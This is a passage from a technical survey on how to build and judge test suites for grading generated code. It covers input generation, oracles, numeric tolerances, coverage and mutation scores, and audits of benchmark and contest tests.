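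EvalPlus also reuses pieces of earlier inputs, which helps in the common-elements task. The faulty function passes on the input [4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4]. If EvalPlus copies the 8 from the first list into the second, the lists share 2, 3, 4 and 8, and the function returns [8, 2, 3, 4], which exposes the fault.

Small changes are much less suited to producing very large inputs, because adding one element at a time will not turn a list of five elements into one of 200,000 within 1,000 steps.

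#### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, the tester writes a description of the valid inputs and a property that every correct output must have, and a tool looks for an input that breaks the property. The method became popular through QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python. A test of the common-elements function might look like this:

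```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

numbers = st.lists(st.integers())

@given(numbers, numbers, numbers)
def test_common(a, b, shared):
    l1, l2 = a + shared, b + shared
    out = common(l1, l2)
    assert set(out) == set(l1) & set(l2)
    assert all(x < y for x, y in zip(out, out[1:]))
```

The tool generates three lists of integers and adds the third to both of the others, so the first two usually share elements. The first assertion requires the output to contain exactly the shared elements. The second requires each element to be smaller than the next, which makes the output sorted and free of repeats.

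By default, Hypothesis tries 100 inputs. If one of them breaks an assertion, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that also fails, for example by deleting elements or moving numbers closer to zero. This is called shrinking. A failure on two lists of twenty large numbers might shrink to two lists containing only 0 and −1, which makes the fault much easier to understand.

Property-based testing doesn't need stored outputs, but its results depend on how the tester describes the inputs. If the tester had limited the integers to between 0 and 7, Hypothesis could have run forever without finding the fault.

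### Inputs aimed at known wrong solutions

The most direct way to strengthen a suite is to study how solutions go wrong and add inputs that expose those mistakes. HardTests prompts a model to come up with flawed solutions, while SAGA, which Ma and colleagues used to strengthen LiveCodeBench's tests, starts from real ones.

For each contest problem, SAGA gives a language model ten correct solutions by different people. The model works out which cases the solutions were written to handle and turns these into classes of inputs and boundary values. SAGA also pairs a person's correct solution with the same person's last failed attempt. The two programs are usually similar, so their differences point to the mistake. The model then looks for inputs on which the two programs give different outputs.

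The model then writes scripts that generate the test inputs, and code that checks whether the inputs are valid and serve their purpose. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs.

Ma and colleagues compared SAGA with three other methods on 270 recent problems, each with about 41 wrong submissions written by people. Every method produced 50 tests per problem.

| Method | Wrong submissions caught | Problems on which it caught all of them |
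|---|---|---|
| TestChain (a model writes complete test cases) | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| EvalPlus | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% |

EvalPlus did worse than random inputs here, although it exposed many faults on HumanEval. Contest problems often need large inputs, which probably explains the difference.

SAGA caught 88.0% of the wrong submissions when it analyzed only correct solutions and 88.2% when it analyzed only failed attempts, so the two sources overlap heavily. If some of the same failed attempts were used both to build the tests and to grade them, the results would favor SAGA, but the 88.0% should be much less affected because it came from correct solutions alone.

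More random inputs did not close the gap. On a larger set of problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 random inputs caught 82.9% of the wrong submissions, whereas 50 of SAGA's caught 93.8%. Ma and colleagues explain the plateau by the similarity of the tests. If ρ is the average correlation between the tests' chances of catching a fault, then n tests are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, this number never exceeds 5, however many tests there are. If each independent test catches a wrong program 30% of the time, five of them catch 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

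This formula is only an approximation. If a generator has any chance of producing a failing input, it will eventually produce one, though that may take millions of tests. So the plateau means that some wrong programs fail only on inputs the generator almost never produces. Changing the generator works better than running it longer.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much each kind of input contributes. Their system combines every small input, random and extreme inputs, and inputs designed to slow programs down. On 720 recent problems from the contest site Codeforces, the full system passed 1.3% of the wrong programs written by language models. That figure rose to 1.7% without the small inputs, 1.6% without the random and extreme inputs, and 1.4% without the inputs designed to slow programs down. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other. However, the differences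 are small, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Any two kinds seem to catch most of the wrong programs that the third would catch, at least when a capable model (here GPT-5) writes the input generators.

### Seven ways to choose inputs for GPU kernels

Most of these studies compare whole systems, which differ in many ways. Sarkar instead changed only the inputs, using 26 small numerical routines, including GPU kernels. Sixteen were correct and ten had a planted fault. Sarkar tested each of seven input strategies eight times on every routine, giving each strategy 80 runs on faulty routines and 128 on correct ones.

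| Strategy | Faulty runs that failed | Correct runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes (128, 256 and 512) | 64% | 0% |
| A mixture of sizes | 71% | 0% |
| The mixture, 16-bit numbers only | 74% | 2% |
| The mixture, 32-bit numbers only | 74% | 0% |
| Boundary sizes (1, 3 and 7) | 78% | 0% |
| The mixture, with 5% of values replaced by special ones | 94% | 73% |
| The mixture, with extreme values throughout | 99% | 94% |

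Boundary sizes found more faults than regular ones and caused no false alarms, but they were not better for every fault. The attention kernel that doesn't divide its scores by √D failed in half of the runs with mixed sizes but in only a quarter of those with boundary sizes, because the error matters little when D is small. A suite of only tiny inputs would often miss this fault, so it also needs typical and large sizes.

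The extreme values seem to find nearly every fault, but 94% of the runs on correct routines also failed, so a failure under this strategy is almost no evidence of a fault.

The false alarms come from NaN, short for "not a number", which computers use for the result of undefined calculations such as zero divided by zero. The last two strategies put NaN and infinity into some inputs. A correct kernel that receives NaN will often return NaN, and so will the reference computation. But Sarkar's checking program treated any NaN in the output as a failure, even when the reference also returned NaN.

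This problem also affects the 99%. Some faulty routines must have failed because of the NaN rather than their planted fault, and Sarkar says the results can't separate the two causes. The check could instead accept NaN wherever the reference also returns it. Until someone repeats the experiment with that change, we won't know how many more faults extreme values find. Sarkar recommends boundary sizes for pass-or-fail decisions, and extreme values only for examining routines that already look suspicious.

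### Model-written tests favor ordinary inputs

Many graders now ask a language model to write the tests. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined what such tests leave out. They gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the source code of 895 complex Java functions. They used four prompting methods and collected 14,320 test suites, of which 10,329 were usable for the analysis. Most of the others failed to compile, failed when run or were only placeholders.

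For each argument of each function, they listed the special values its type allows and checked whether the tests used them. For example, a number can be negative, and a string can be empty or null (Java's value for "no object", like `None` in Python).

| Special value | Share of cases in which the tests included it |
|---|---|
| True or false | about 93% |
| Empty list or string | 38.8% |
| Null | 34.8% |
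| Negative number | 23.8% |

When an input could only be true or false, the models nearly always tried both. They were much less likely to include values that the code doesn't suggest. Negative and empty inputs were also among the most neglected in a second set of 700 simpler functions, so code complexity doesn't fully explain the gap.

These percentages may be somewhat too low, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments in the tests. Shi and colleagues also derived most of the special values from the argument types, so a tester can be right to leave some out, such as negative numbers when a function's precondition excludes them.

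Some models included null in their tests much more often when they first had to write a plan covering the inputs, branches and errors to test than when they were simply asked for tests. With the plan, GPT-5.4 went from including null in 33% of the applicable cases to 66%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 31% to 62%. Gemma 4, a smaller model with 31 billion parameters, improved only from 22% to 33%. A grader who uses a model to write tests should therefore give it an explicit list of input classes and boundary values, then check that the finished suite contains them.

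## Where do the expected outputs come from, and when do tests reject correct code?

A test input is of little use without an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the output is right. A weak oracle can miss a fault even when the input triggers it. A program can easily generate inputs, but each one needs its own expected output, a difficulty that testing researchers call the oracle problem. When Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval's 164 tasks to an average of 764 inputs each, they needed about 125,000 expected outputs.

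### Values worked out by hand

The simplest oracle is a value that a person works out from the task description. It doesn't depend on any program, so it can expose a fault in the reference solution as well as in a candidate. That advantage disappears if the person runs their own solution and copies the result.

People can only work out answers to small inputs, and they make mistakes. *CodeContests+* (2025), a paper on generating tests for contest problems, mentions that professional problem setters prepared a wrong test case for the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest.

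### Reference solutions

A reference solution can provide expected outputs for any number of inputs, but those outputs are wrong wherever the solution is wrong. Liu and colleagues checked HumanEval's reference solutions by writing their own and comparing the two on the same inputs, and found 18 defects.

| Defect in the reference solution | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 10 |
| Unhandled edge case, such as an empty list | 5 |
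| Too slow on inputs of reasonable size | 3 |

The date checker that rejects the 31st is one of the ten with wrong logic. If a grader used the checker's output as the expected result for December 31, a correct function would fail, and a function with the same missing parentheses would pass. One wrong reference can therefore cause both false rejects and false accepts.

These defects probably had little effect on the original HumanEval scores, because most of the benchmark's test suites use stored values. They matter when someone runs the reference on new inputs, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all the references for HumanEval+.

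A later audit, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), found that 17 of HumanEval's 164 original references failed stronger tests, and confirmed a defect in one more that had passed them. But it also found three programs for which the oracle's expected output was wrong. A disagreement between two implementations therefore doesn't alone show which one is wrong.

Both programs must also receive the same input, including any random numbers. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026), three correct kernels showed apparent errors of 140% because they and their references had started from different random weights.

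### Slow but simple solutions

A brute-force solution tries every possibility or follows the definition step by step. Such programs are usually short and hard to get wrong, so they are a good check on an optimized reference solution. For example, two nested loops can check a fast formula for summing the products of all pairs in a list. For the list [1, 2, 3], the loops add 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, and the formula gives (6² − 14)/2 = 11.

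The brute-force solution is far too slow to supply expected outputs for the longest permitted lists. A grader can compare the reference solution with it on thousands of small inputs, then use the reference for large ones, but this misses any fault that appears only at large sizes. It may also miss a misreading of the task if the same person wrote both programs.

### Agreement among independent solutions

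If many people have solved a task, the grader can run several of their solutions and take the most common output as the expected one. Yang and colleagues used a contest problem only if ten correct human solutions gave identical outputs for the same test inputs.

Agreement between programs would be very strong evidence that their output is correct if the programs failed independently. If three programs were each wrong on 1% of inputs, two or more would be wrong on the same input only about 0.03% of the time. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 by having 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The programs decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, they failed together much more often than independence would predict.

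In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They paired 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and kept the 48 that passed 200 screening tests. Of a million random inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs from different agents and in different languages often had the same faults, many of them involving difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

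Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the single-program rate, a majority vote would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs on average, since 3 × (387/1,000,000)² is about 0.0000005.

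Expected outputs can be wrong even when they come from several accepted solutions. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) took expected outputs from eight accepted solutions per contest problem. They later withdrew 125 apparent bugs, 123 of them in one problem, because a larger pool of solutions agreed with the supposedly faulty programs.

### Comparing a model's programs with each other

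Sometimes there is no trusted solution at all. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, ask the model for several programs and compare their outputs. They define two probabilities for a task:

- The error E is the probability that a randomly chosen program gives a wrong output on a randomly chosen input.
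- The incoherence I is the probability that two randomly chosen programs give different outputs on such an input.

Two outputs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the probability of that is at most E + E. Therefore

I ≤ 2E.

If the programs disagree 30% of the time, their average error rate is at least 15%. A grader can measure the disagreement rate without knowing any correct answers.

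However, agreement among the programs does not limit how large the error can be. If they all give the same wrong output, I is 0 even though E may be 1. This would have happened in the MBPP task of removing a character's first and last occurrence, where every solution from Austin and colleagues' best model made the same mistake.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on 426 MBPP tasks, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs.

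| Average over the 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with errors on which the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Error across all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Error on tasks where the programs never disagreed | 19% | 5% |

Agreement lowered the expected error, but 19% remained on MBPP. Some of that may come from ambiguous descriptions or wrong references, which Valentin and colleagues acknowledge as a possible problem.

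Sampling more programs reveals more errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the share of faulty tasks detected rose from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty, while the cost rose from about $2 to $44. Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 only improved detection from 68% to 74%. Making the model's word choice less random hurt detection, because the model then repeated the same mistakes across programs.

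Ranking the models by disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by pass@1, with correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable way to compare models when there are no reference solutions. It is much less useful for grading one function, because it doesn't identify which program is wrong.

Correct programs can disagree on a task with several right answers. Valentin and colleagues' claim that the method produces no false positives is therefore true only if every input has exactly one right output.

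### Properties and checkers

For some tasks, a program can check an answer without having an expected output to compare it with. To check the prime factors of a number, it can confirm that each is prime and that their product equals the number. Such checks work on large inputs and accept every right answer.

Property checks can accept wrong answers, because a wrong answer may have the property too. The outputs of softmax must add up to 1, but so do the outputs of a function that ignores its input and returns 1/n for each of n numbers. For a task that asks for the shortest route between two points, a checker can easily confirm that a route is valid, but not that it is the shortest. For that, it can compare the route's length with that of the reference solution's route.

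Contest sites use checkers of this kind, and Zhou and colleagues' test generator uses a language model to write them. Since a checker can also be wrong, the system chooses among several candidates, as it does for validators, by trying them on outputs that look reasonable but may contain mistakes.

A language model can also act as the oracle. In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) show a model the task description, an input and the candidate's output, and ask whether the output is right. They hide the code because models tend to follow what the code does instead of what the description requires. The correlation between the model's verdicts and the truth (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.51 to 0.66 on LiveCodeBench and 0.25 to 0.43 on a second set of contest problems.

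That is too unreliable for grading single functions, although the three models were fairly small and did not use extended reasoning. The method also discards inputs that crash the candidate, because the fault could lie in either the input or the code, so it misses functions whose only fault is crashing on valid inputs.

### Correct solutions that failed their tests

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran the CodeContests test suites on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, 35 (29%) had listed solutions that failed. One failing solution is enough for a problem to count, so the tests don't necessarily reject 29% of correct solutions. A few of the listed solutions may also be wrong.

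Brown and colleagues identify two reasons tests reject correct code. One is that some problems have several right answers, but the tests accept only one. For example, a function that must return any two numbers from [1, 2, 3, 4] that add up to 5 can return 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. A model passes only if it happens to choose the expected pair, which becomes more likely with repeated attempts. A checker that accepts any valid pair avoids this problem.

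The other cause is inputs outside the problem's domain. CodeContests includes altered inputs to strengthen its tests, but some of them break the problem's rules, for example by containing a zero where the description required a positive integer. Correct solutions can behave differently on such inputs, so adding altered inputs caused false rejects as well as reducing false accepts.

### Behavior that the description never states

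A task description may not specify what a function should do in some cases. If the task is to average a list and the description doesn't cover empty lists, a function could reasonably return 0, return `None` or raise an error. A test that requires one of these behaviors rejects functions that do either of the others.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied 110 programs that passed the visible tests of HumanEval+ or MBPP+ but failed the hidden ones. Two AI raters agreed that 68 of the failures (62%) depended on an output that the task description didn't specify. Some programs that fail the larger suites may therefore have produced defensible outputs.

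The 62% is uncertain, because no person rated the programs and one rater was the AI agent that carried out the study. The ratings have some outside support from another research team, which had already listed 12 MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Dong's study included 11 of these tasks, and the raters judged 9 of those 11 undetermined.

Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, found a much larger effect in SciCode, a benchmark in which models write functions for research problems in science. Experts examined all 65 test problems and classified 262 defects, 192 of which could make the tests reject a correct solution. The table lists four common kinds that required scientific knowledge to recognize. (A few of these defects may not have caused rejections.)

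| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| The description leaves a convention open, such as a sign or a starting index | 77 |
| The expected value is wrong | 33 |
| The test depends on one particular sequence of random numbers | 22 |
| The tolerance is too tight | 13 |

In one problem, the description asked for a filter that excludes values on a boundary, but the reference solution included them, so a function that followed the description would have failed the tests.

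After the repairs, 12 recent models solved 84–98% of the individual steps, up from 45–60%. The share of whole problems solved rose more, from 9–27% to 69–92%, because one faulty test in any step had been enough to fail the whole problem. The models wrote new code from the clarified descriptions, so some of the improvement may come from the extra guidance. Hu and colleagues say they added only what a well-posed problem needs, but no outside group has checked their corrections.

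### How close does a number have to be?

Computers round most decimal numbers, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A test that requires exact equality would reject one of two correct functions that add these numbers in different orders, so graders allow a tolerance.

The simplest rule accepts an output if it differs from the true value by at most a fixed amount, such as 0.01. Under that rule, a function that returns only zeros passes whenever every true value is within 0.01 of zero. Agarwal and colleagues found that zeros would pass on 4 of the first 60 problems in KernelBench. On those 4 problems, the largest correct outputs ranged from 0.000004 to 0.0068.

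Two wrong kernels in their experiments passed because of this. Both were attempts at the softmax task described earlier, in which each row of 393,216 outputs must add up to 1:

- One kernel applied softmax separately to pieces of 1,024 numbers. Each piece added up to 1, so each row added up to 384. The average output was about 0.001 instead of 0.0000025, which is 384 times too large but still well within 0.01. The benchmark scored the kernel as 1.741 times faster than the standard version, and Agarwal and colleagues considered it their best result for two days.
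- The other kernel filled in only 0.3% of its output, and its rows added up to 0.0026. It scored as 283 times faster. The researchers investigated it only because such a speed was physically impossible.

A relative tolerance, such as 1% of the true value, would reject both kernels. But it can also reject correct code when the true value is zero or nearly zero, because even a tiny rounding error can then exceed the tolerance. When Agarwal and colleagues measured errors this way, three correct kernels appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

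The usual alternative combines the two. *MKEvolve* (2026), which describes a system for writing kernels, gives the rule as

|a − y| ≤ α + ρ|y|,

where α is the absolute tolerance and ρ is the relative one. The table applies four rules to two harmless rounding errors and one wrong output.

| True value | Output | Should pass? | Absolute, 0.01 | Relative, 1% | Mixed, 0.01 and 1% | Mixed, 0.000001 and 1% |
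|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000.5 | Yes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0 | 0.0000001 | Yes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 0.0000025 | 0 | No | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Only the last rule is right in all three cases, and only because its α suits the size of these outputs. KernelBench also uses a mixed rule, with both tolerances set to 0.01 for 16-bit numbers, but it missed the two wrong kernels because α was thousands of times larger than the correct outputs. *MKEvolve* notes that a suitable tolerance depends on the number format, the operation, the inputs and the size of the arrays. According to Sarkar, benchmarks typically set tolerances 10 to 1,000 times looser than the errors of the kernels they test.

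A mixed rule can also reject correct code when large positive and negative numbers cancel. The rounding error grows with the size of the numbers, but the relative allowance depends only on their small total. Du and colleagues found that a correct kernel summing 4,096 terms could exceed the official tolerance if the inputs had mixed signs and were 300 times their usual size. Much larger inputs did not cause this failure when they all had the same sign.

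One solution is to measure how much correct code varies. *MKEvolve* runs each operation 20 times and sets the tolerance a little above the largest error. Agarwal and colleagues instead divide the total error by the total size of the correct output, so an output of all zeros always has an error of 100%. This method can hide mistakes in small values. If the correct outputs are 100 and 1 and a function returns 100 and 0, the error is about 1%, which is below their limit of 2%. They also check properties where they can. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would have caught both softmax kernels.

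### Adding tests without rejecting correct code

Under the strict rule, an added test can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. Adding tests therefore can't increase false accepts or reduce false rejects.

Suppose each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly rejecting a correct function, independently of the others. A suite of n tests then rejects a correct function with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for 10 tests and 53% for 764. In practice, faulty tests tend to cluster, because one wrong reference solution can give many tests of the same task wrong expected outputs. Even so, a large suite needs a much lower rate of faulty tests than a small one to keep false rejections equally rare.

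A validator catches invalid inputs. Xie and colleagues dropped 1,094 contest submissions from their list of suspected bugs because every input that broke them was invalid, which left 906. A validator can't catch a wrong expected output for a valid input.

Known correct solutions help with both problems, since a grader can run every new test on them and investigate any failure. *CodeHacker* (2026), which generates tests to expose faulty contest solutions, measures the share of supposedly correct solutions that still pass and the share of known wrong solutions that fail. A useful test suite needs both shares to be high, because a suite that rejected every solution would still score perfectly on the second.

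*CodeHacker* interprets a drop in the share of supposedly correct solutions that pass as a sign that some were wrong all along, but the results from CodeContests show that the tests may be at fault instead. A grader can often tell which is the case by checking the input against the task description and running a brute-force solution. If only one of ten known solutions fails, that solution is probably wrong, but if their outputs fall into several groups, the task may have more than one right answer.

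Known solutions are a weaker safeguard if they all work the same way. Suppose the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to 5. Ten solutions that search the list from the left will all return the same pair, such as 1 and 4. A test that accepts only this pair would pass all ten but reject a correct function that returns 2 and 3.

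## How can you tell whether a test suite is strong enough?

The most direct check is to run the suite on functions already known to be right or wrong. A strong suite passes the right ones and fails the wrong ones. Collecting such functions takes work, so testers often rely on coverage and mutation score instead, which need only the suite and one program.

### Three measures on one function

Here is a reference solution for the odd-elements task, this time written as a loop:

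```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(0, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 == 1:
            total = total + lst[i]
    return total
```

*Coverage* is the share of a program that the tests execute. Statement coverage counts how many of this function's five statements run at least once. Branch coverage counts how many of its four decision outcomes occur. There are four because the loop can continue or stop and the condition can be true or false.

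*Mutation score* is the share of small deliberate faults that the tests detect. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. The table shows eight mutants and, for each, the first of the task's three tests that kills it.

| Original code | Mutant | First test that kills it |
|---|---|---|
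| `total = 0` | `total = 1` | [5, 8, 7, 1] |
| `range(0, len(lst), 2)` | `range(1, len(lst), 2)` | [5, 8, 7, 1] |
| `range(0, len(lst), 2)` | `range(0, len(lst), 3)` | [5, 8, 7, 1] |
| `total + lst[i]` | `total - lst[i]` | [5, 8, 7, 1] |
| `== 1` | `!= 1` | [5, 8, 7, 1] |
| `range(0, len(lst), 2)` | `range(0, len(lst) - 1, 2)` | [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] |
| `== 1` | `<= 1` | [30, 13, 24, 321] |
| `== 1` | `>= 1` | None |

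No test can kill the last mutant. The remainder after division by 2 is always 0 or 1, so "at least 1" means the same as "equal to 1". Testers leave such equivalent mutants out of the score, but may have to find them by hand.

The third measure is the share of known wrong solutions that the suite rejects. Suppose we have four: candidate B, which doesn't check for oddness; candidate C, which reads only positions 0, 2 and 4; a function that always returns 0; and a function that counts each repeated value only once. In the next table, we add the tests one at a time.

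| Tests used | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Known wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 8, 7, 1] | 100% | 75% | 71% | 25% |
| and [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | 100% | 75% | 86% | 50% |
| and [30, 13, 24, 321] | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| and [2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 7] | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The task's own three tests reach 100% branch coverage and a 100% mutation score, but the faulty candidate C still passes them. The reference solution doesn't limit positions as C does, so it has no branch that would expose the fault, and none of the small changes made in mutation testing introduces such a limit. C fails the fourth test, but a function that ignores everything after position 6 would still pass all four.

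A tester can also measure coverage on the candidate instead of the reference solution. This can reveal code that no test has reached, such as the branch for `a == 12345` in the faulty `cube_of_sum`. It doesn't help with the Woodall program, whose only statement is `return n == 383`, because any test executes all of it.

Coverage also doesn't depend on the expected outputs, so a tester could delete them all without changing it. Mutation score does depend on what the tests check, so the two measures can differ widely. CodeAssay's tests, for example, have 98.5% statement coverage but a mutation score of 82.6%.

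In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) found that coverage hardly distinguished one test suite from another. Ten model configurations wrote tests for 100 Python classes (bundles of related functions) under four prompts. Among the suites that ran, coverage was close to its maximum for every combination of model and prompt, but average mutation scores ranged from 90.2% to 96.2% across the ten configurations.

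A test suite with a high overall score can still test some kinds of code poorly. Shi and colleagues scored how well model-written tests check each kind of Java construct, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests scored only 0.10 on catch blocks, the code that runs after an error. A tester should therefore look at which branches and mutants the tests miss, as well as how many.

### Do these measures help with faults that language models write?

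Hamidi and colleagues tested this. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks. Half of the programs came from the original task descriptions and half from versions with deliberate defects, such as missing details. The researchers compared the programs with reference solutions on an enlarged set of tests and found 73,785 faulty ones.

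They then kept only the faults that were hard to find. They defined a fault's difficulty as the share of tests that do not expose it, and selected in two steps:

| Step | Faulty programs left |
|---|---|
| All faulty programs | 73,785 |
| Remove the 43,272 with a difficulty below 0.75 | 30,513 |
| Keep each model's hardest fault on each task | 6,066 |

The paper describes the 43,272 faults it removed as ones that almost any test would reveal. That overstates how easy some of them are to detect, because the cutoff removes every fault that more than a quarter of the tests expose. A fault that 30% of tests expose would go undetected by five randomly chosen tests about 17% of the time.

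A language model wrote about ten tests for each of the remaining 6,066 programs. The researchers built each suite by picking from these tests at random and keeping a test only if it raised the coverage or mutation score. They stopped when the suite scored as high as all the tests together, and repeated the process 100 times for each program and measure.

#### Triggering a fault and detecting it

A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. It *detects* the fault if the program's output also differs from the test's expected output. Suppose a model writes a test for candidate C with the input [2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 7]. C returns 0 instead of 7, so the test triggers the fault. But if the model read C's code and wrote 0 as the expected output, C passes and the test doesn't detect the fault.

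The table shows how often the sampled suites did each. The published averages weight all 20 combinations of model and benchmark equally, even though some contain fewer than 25 faults and others more than 800. The third column, calculated from the published results, weights every fault equally.

| Suites chosen by | Faults triggered | Triggered, counting every fault equally | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
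| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 37% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 44% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 40% | 1.8% |

None of the three measures was clearly best. Suites chosen by branch coverage triggered more faults than those chosen by mutation score for all five models on MBPP, but the mutation-score suites triggered more for three of the five on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use many software libraries. Suites chosen by any of the measures did little better than random suites with the same number of tests.

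The triggering rates in the table are low partly because Hamidi and colleagues selected the hardest 8% of the faulty programs. Five random tests would trigger the median fault among the original 73,785 about 87% of the time. The table's rates are useful for judging a suite that already catches the easy faults, but they don't show that suites miss two-thirds of all faults. Some of the "faults" may also be reasonable readings of the deliberately defective descriptions.

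The gap between triggering and detection arises mainly because the model was given the faulty program when it wrote the tests, and often recorded its output as the expected output. Selection can't explain the gap, because both columns describe the same faults and the same tests.

Hiding the code from the model helped somewhat. Hamidi and colleagues gave the model only the task description and an input that triggered the fault, and asked it to write the check. For suites chosen by mutation score, average detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points, and in the best case it rose from 1% to 28.6%. For suites chosen by either kind of coverage, the reported rates didn't change. The researchers attributed this to changing only the checks and not the inputs, but detection depends on the checks, so those suites should have improved too, which makes their unchanged rates hard to interpret.

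The detection rates matter most when a model writes both the function and its tests. A grader with a reliable reference solution can compare outputs directly and so detect every fault the inputs trigger.

### Why did earlier studies favor mutation testing?

Mutation testing had shown a clearer advantage in research on human-written programs. *An Empirical Study on Mutation, Statement and Branch Coverage Fault Revelation* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) compared statement coverage, branch coverage and two forms of mutation score. One of the mutation scores revealed the most faults.

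*Assessment and Improvement of the Practical Use of Mutation* (Titcheu Chekam, 2019) describes the experiment in detail. It used 70 real faults from four sets of C programs, including the text-search tool Grep, with about 145,000 lines of code in total. The two forms of mutation score differ in when they count a mutant as killed. Weak mutation requires only that the change affect the program's state immediately after the altered statement, while strong mutation requires that it affect the output. For example, the faulty GPU kernel that adds up half a column gets the wrong sum, but GELU turns both that sum and the correct one into nearly zero, so a test would kill it under weak mutation but not under strong mutation.

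Strong mutation revealed more faults than the other measures, but only at high scores. Below a certain threshold, raising the score did not help the tests reveal more faults. A suite with a mutation score of 50% may therefore be no better at finding real faults than one with a score of 40%.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they drew their suites from very different collections of tests. The earlier study had hundreds or thousands of tests for each set of programs, and the researchers wrote more by hand until several tests could reveal each fault. Hamidi and colleagues had about ten model-written tests per program, and if none of the ten triggers the fault, no method of choosing among them can reveal it.

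Hamidi and colleagues suggest another explanation, that language models make different mistakes from people and mutants resemble human mistakes more closely. This is plausible, but they didn't run the same experiment on human faults, so they can't separate the effect of the faults from that of the tests.

#### Comparing models and comparing suites

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* that the usefulness of coverage and mutation scores depends on what the tester compares. They collected 318 faulty Java methods and their corrected versions, then used 11 models to write more than 100,000 tests for them.

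When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, the models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also caught more of the real faults, with a correlation of 0.86. Mutation score correlated equally well with the faults caught. Both correlations rest on only 13 data points, including two each for the two models that ran in two settings. The correlations were weak across different groups of suites by the same model. The scores can therefore help a grader choose a model to write tests, but they are much less useful for choosing between suites from the same model.

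When the models wrote tests from the faulty code, coverage was a poor measure even for comparing models. One method should have treated two pieces of text as equal whenever they contained the same characters. The faulty version returned "false" if Java stored the two in different formats, and a model that read this version wrote a test requiring "false".

Zhao and colleagues point out that mutation testing normally requires every test to pass on the unchanged program. If that program is faulty, the tests that expose its fault fail, and the tester has to leave them out. It is therefore better to measure mutation score on a reference solution.

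### An audit of official contest tests

Contest sites have some of the strongest test suites available, but Xie and colleagues found that these also accept wrong programs. Their August 2026 audit covered 106 AtCoder problems. For each, they took up to 200 C++ programs that people had submitted and the official tests had accepted, 20,375 in all.

Five AI coding agents, which can write and run programs on their own, each built a new suite of up to 50 inputs per problem. Each agent saw only the problem statement and one accepted solution, not the official tests or the programs under audit, so it had to look for likely mistakes in general rather than target a particular program.

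#### From 746 suspects to 589 wrong programs

The main analysis used the inputs written by OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5.4. A program became a suspect if it crashed or gave an unexpected answer on one of these inputs but not on the official ones. The expected answer was the one on which most of eight accepted solutions agreed. Xie and colleagues then removed the false alarms:

| Reason for removal | Programs removed | Programs left |
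|---|---|---|
| Initial suspects | | 746 |
| The official tests did reject the program, for being too slow | 10 | 736 |
| The failure did not recur reliably when the program ran again | 7 | 729 |
| A vote among more accepted programs contradicted the expected answer | 125 | 604 |
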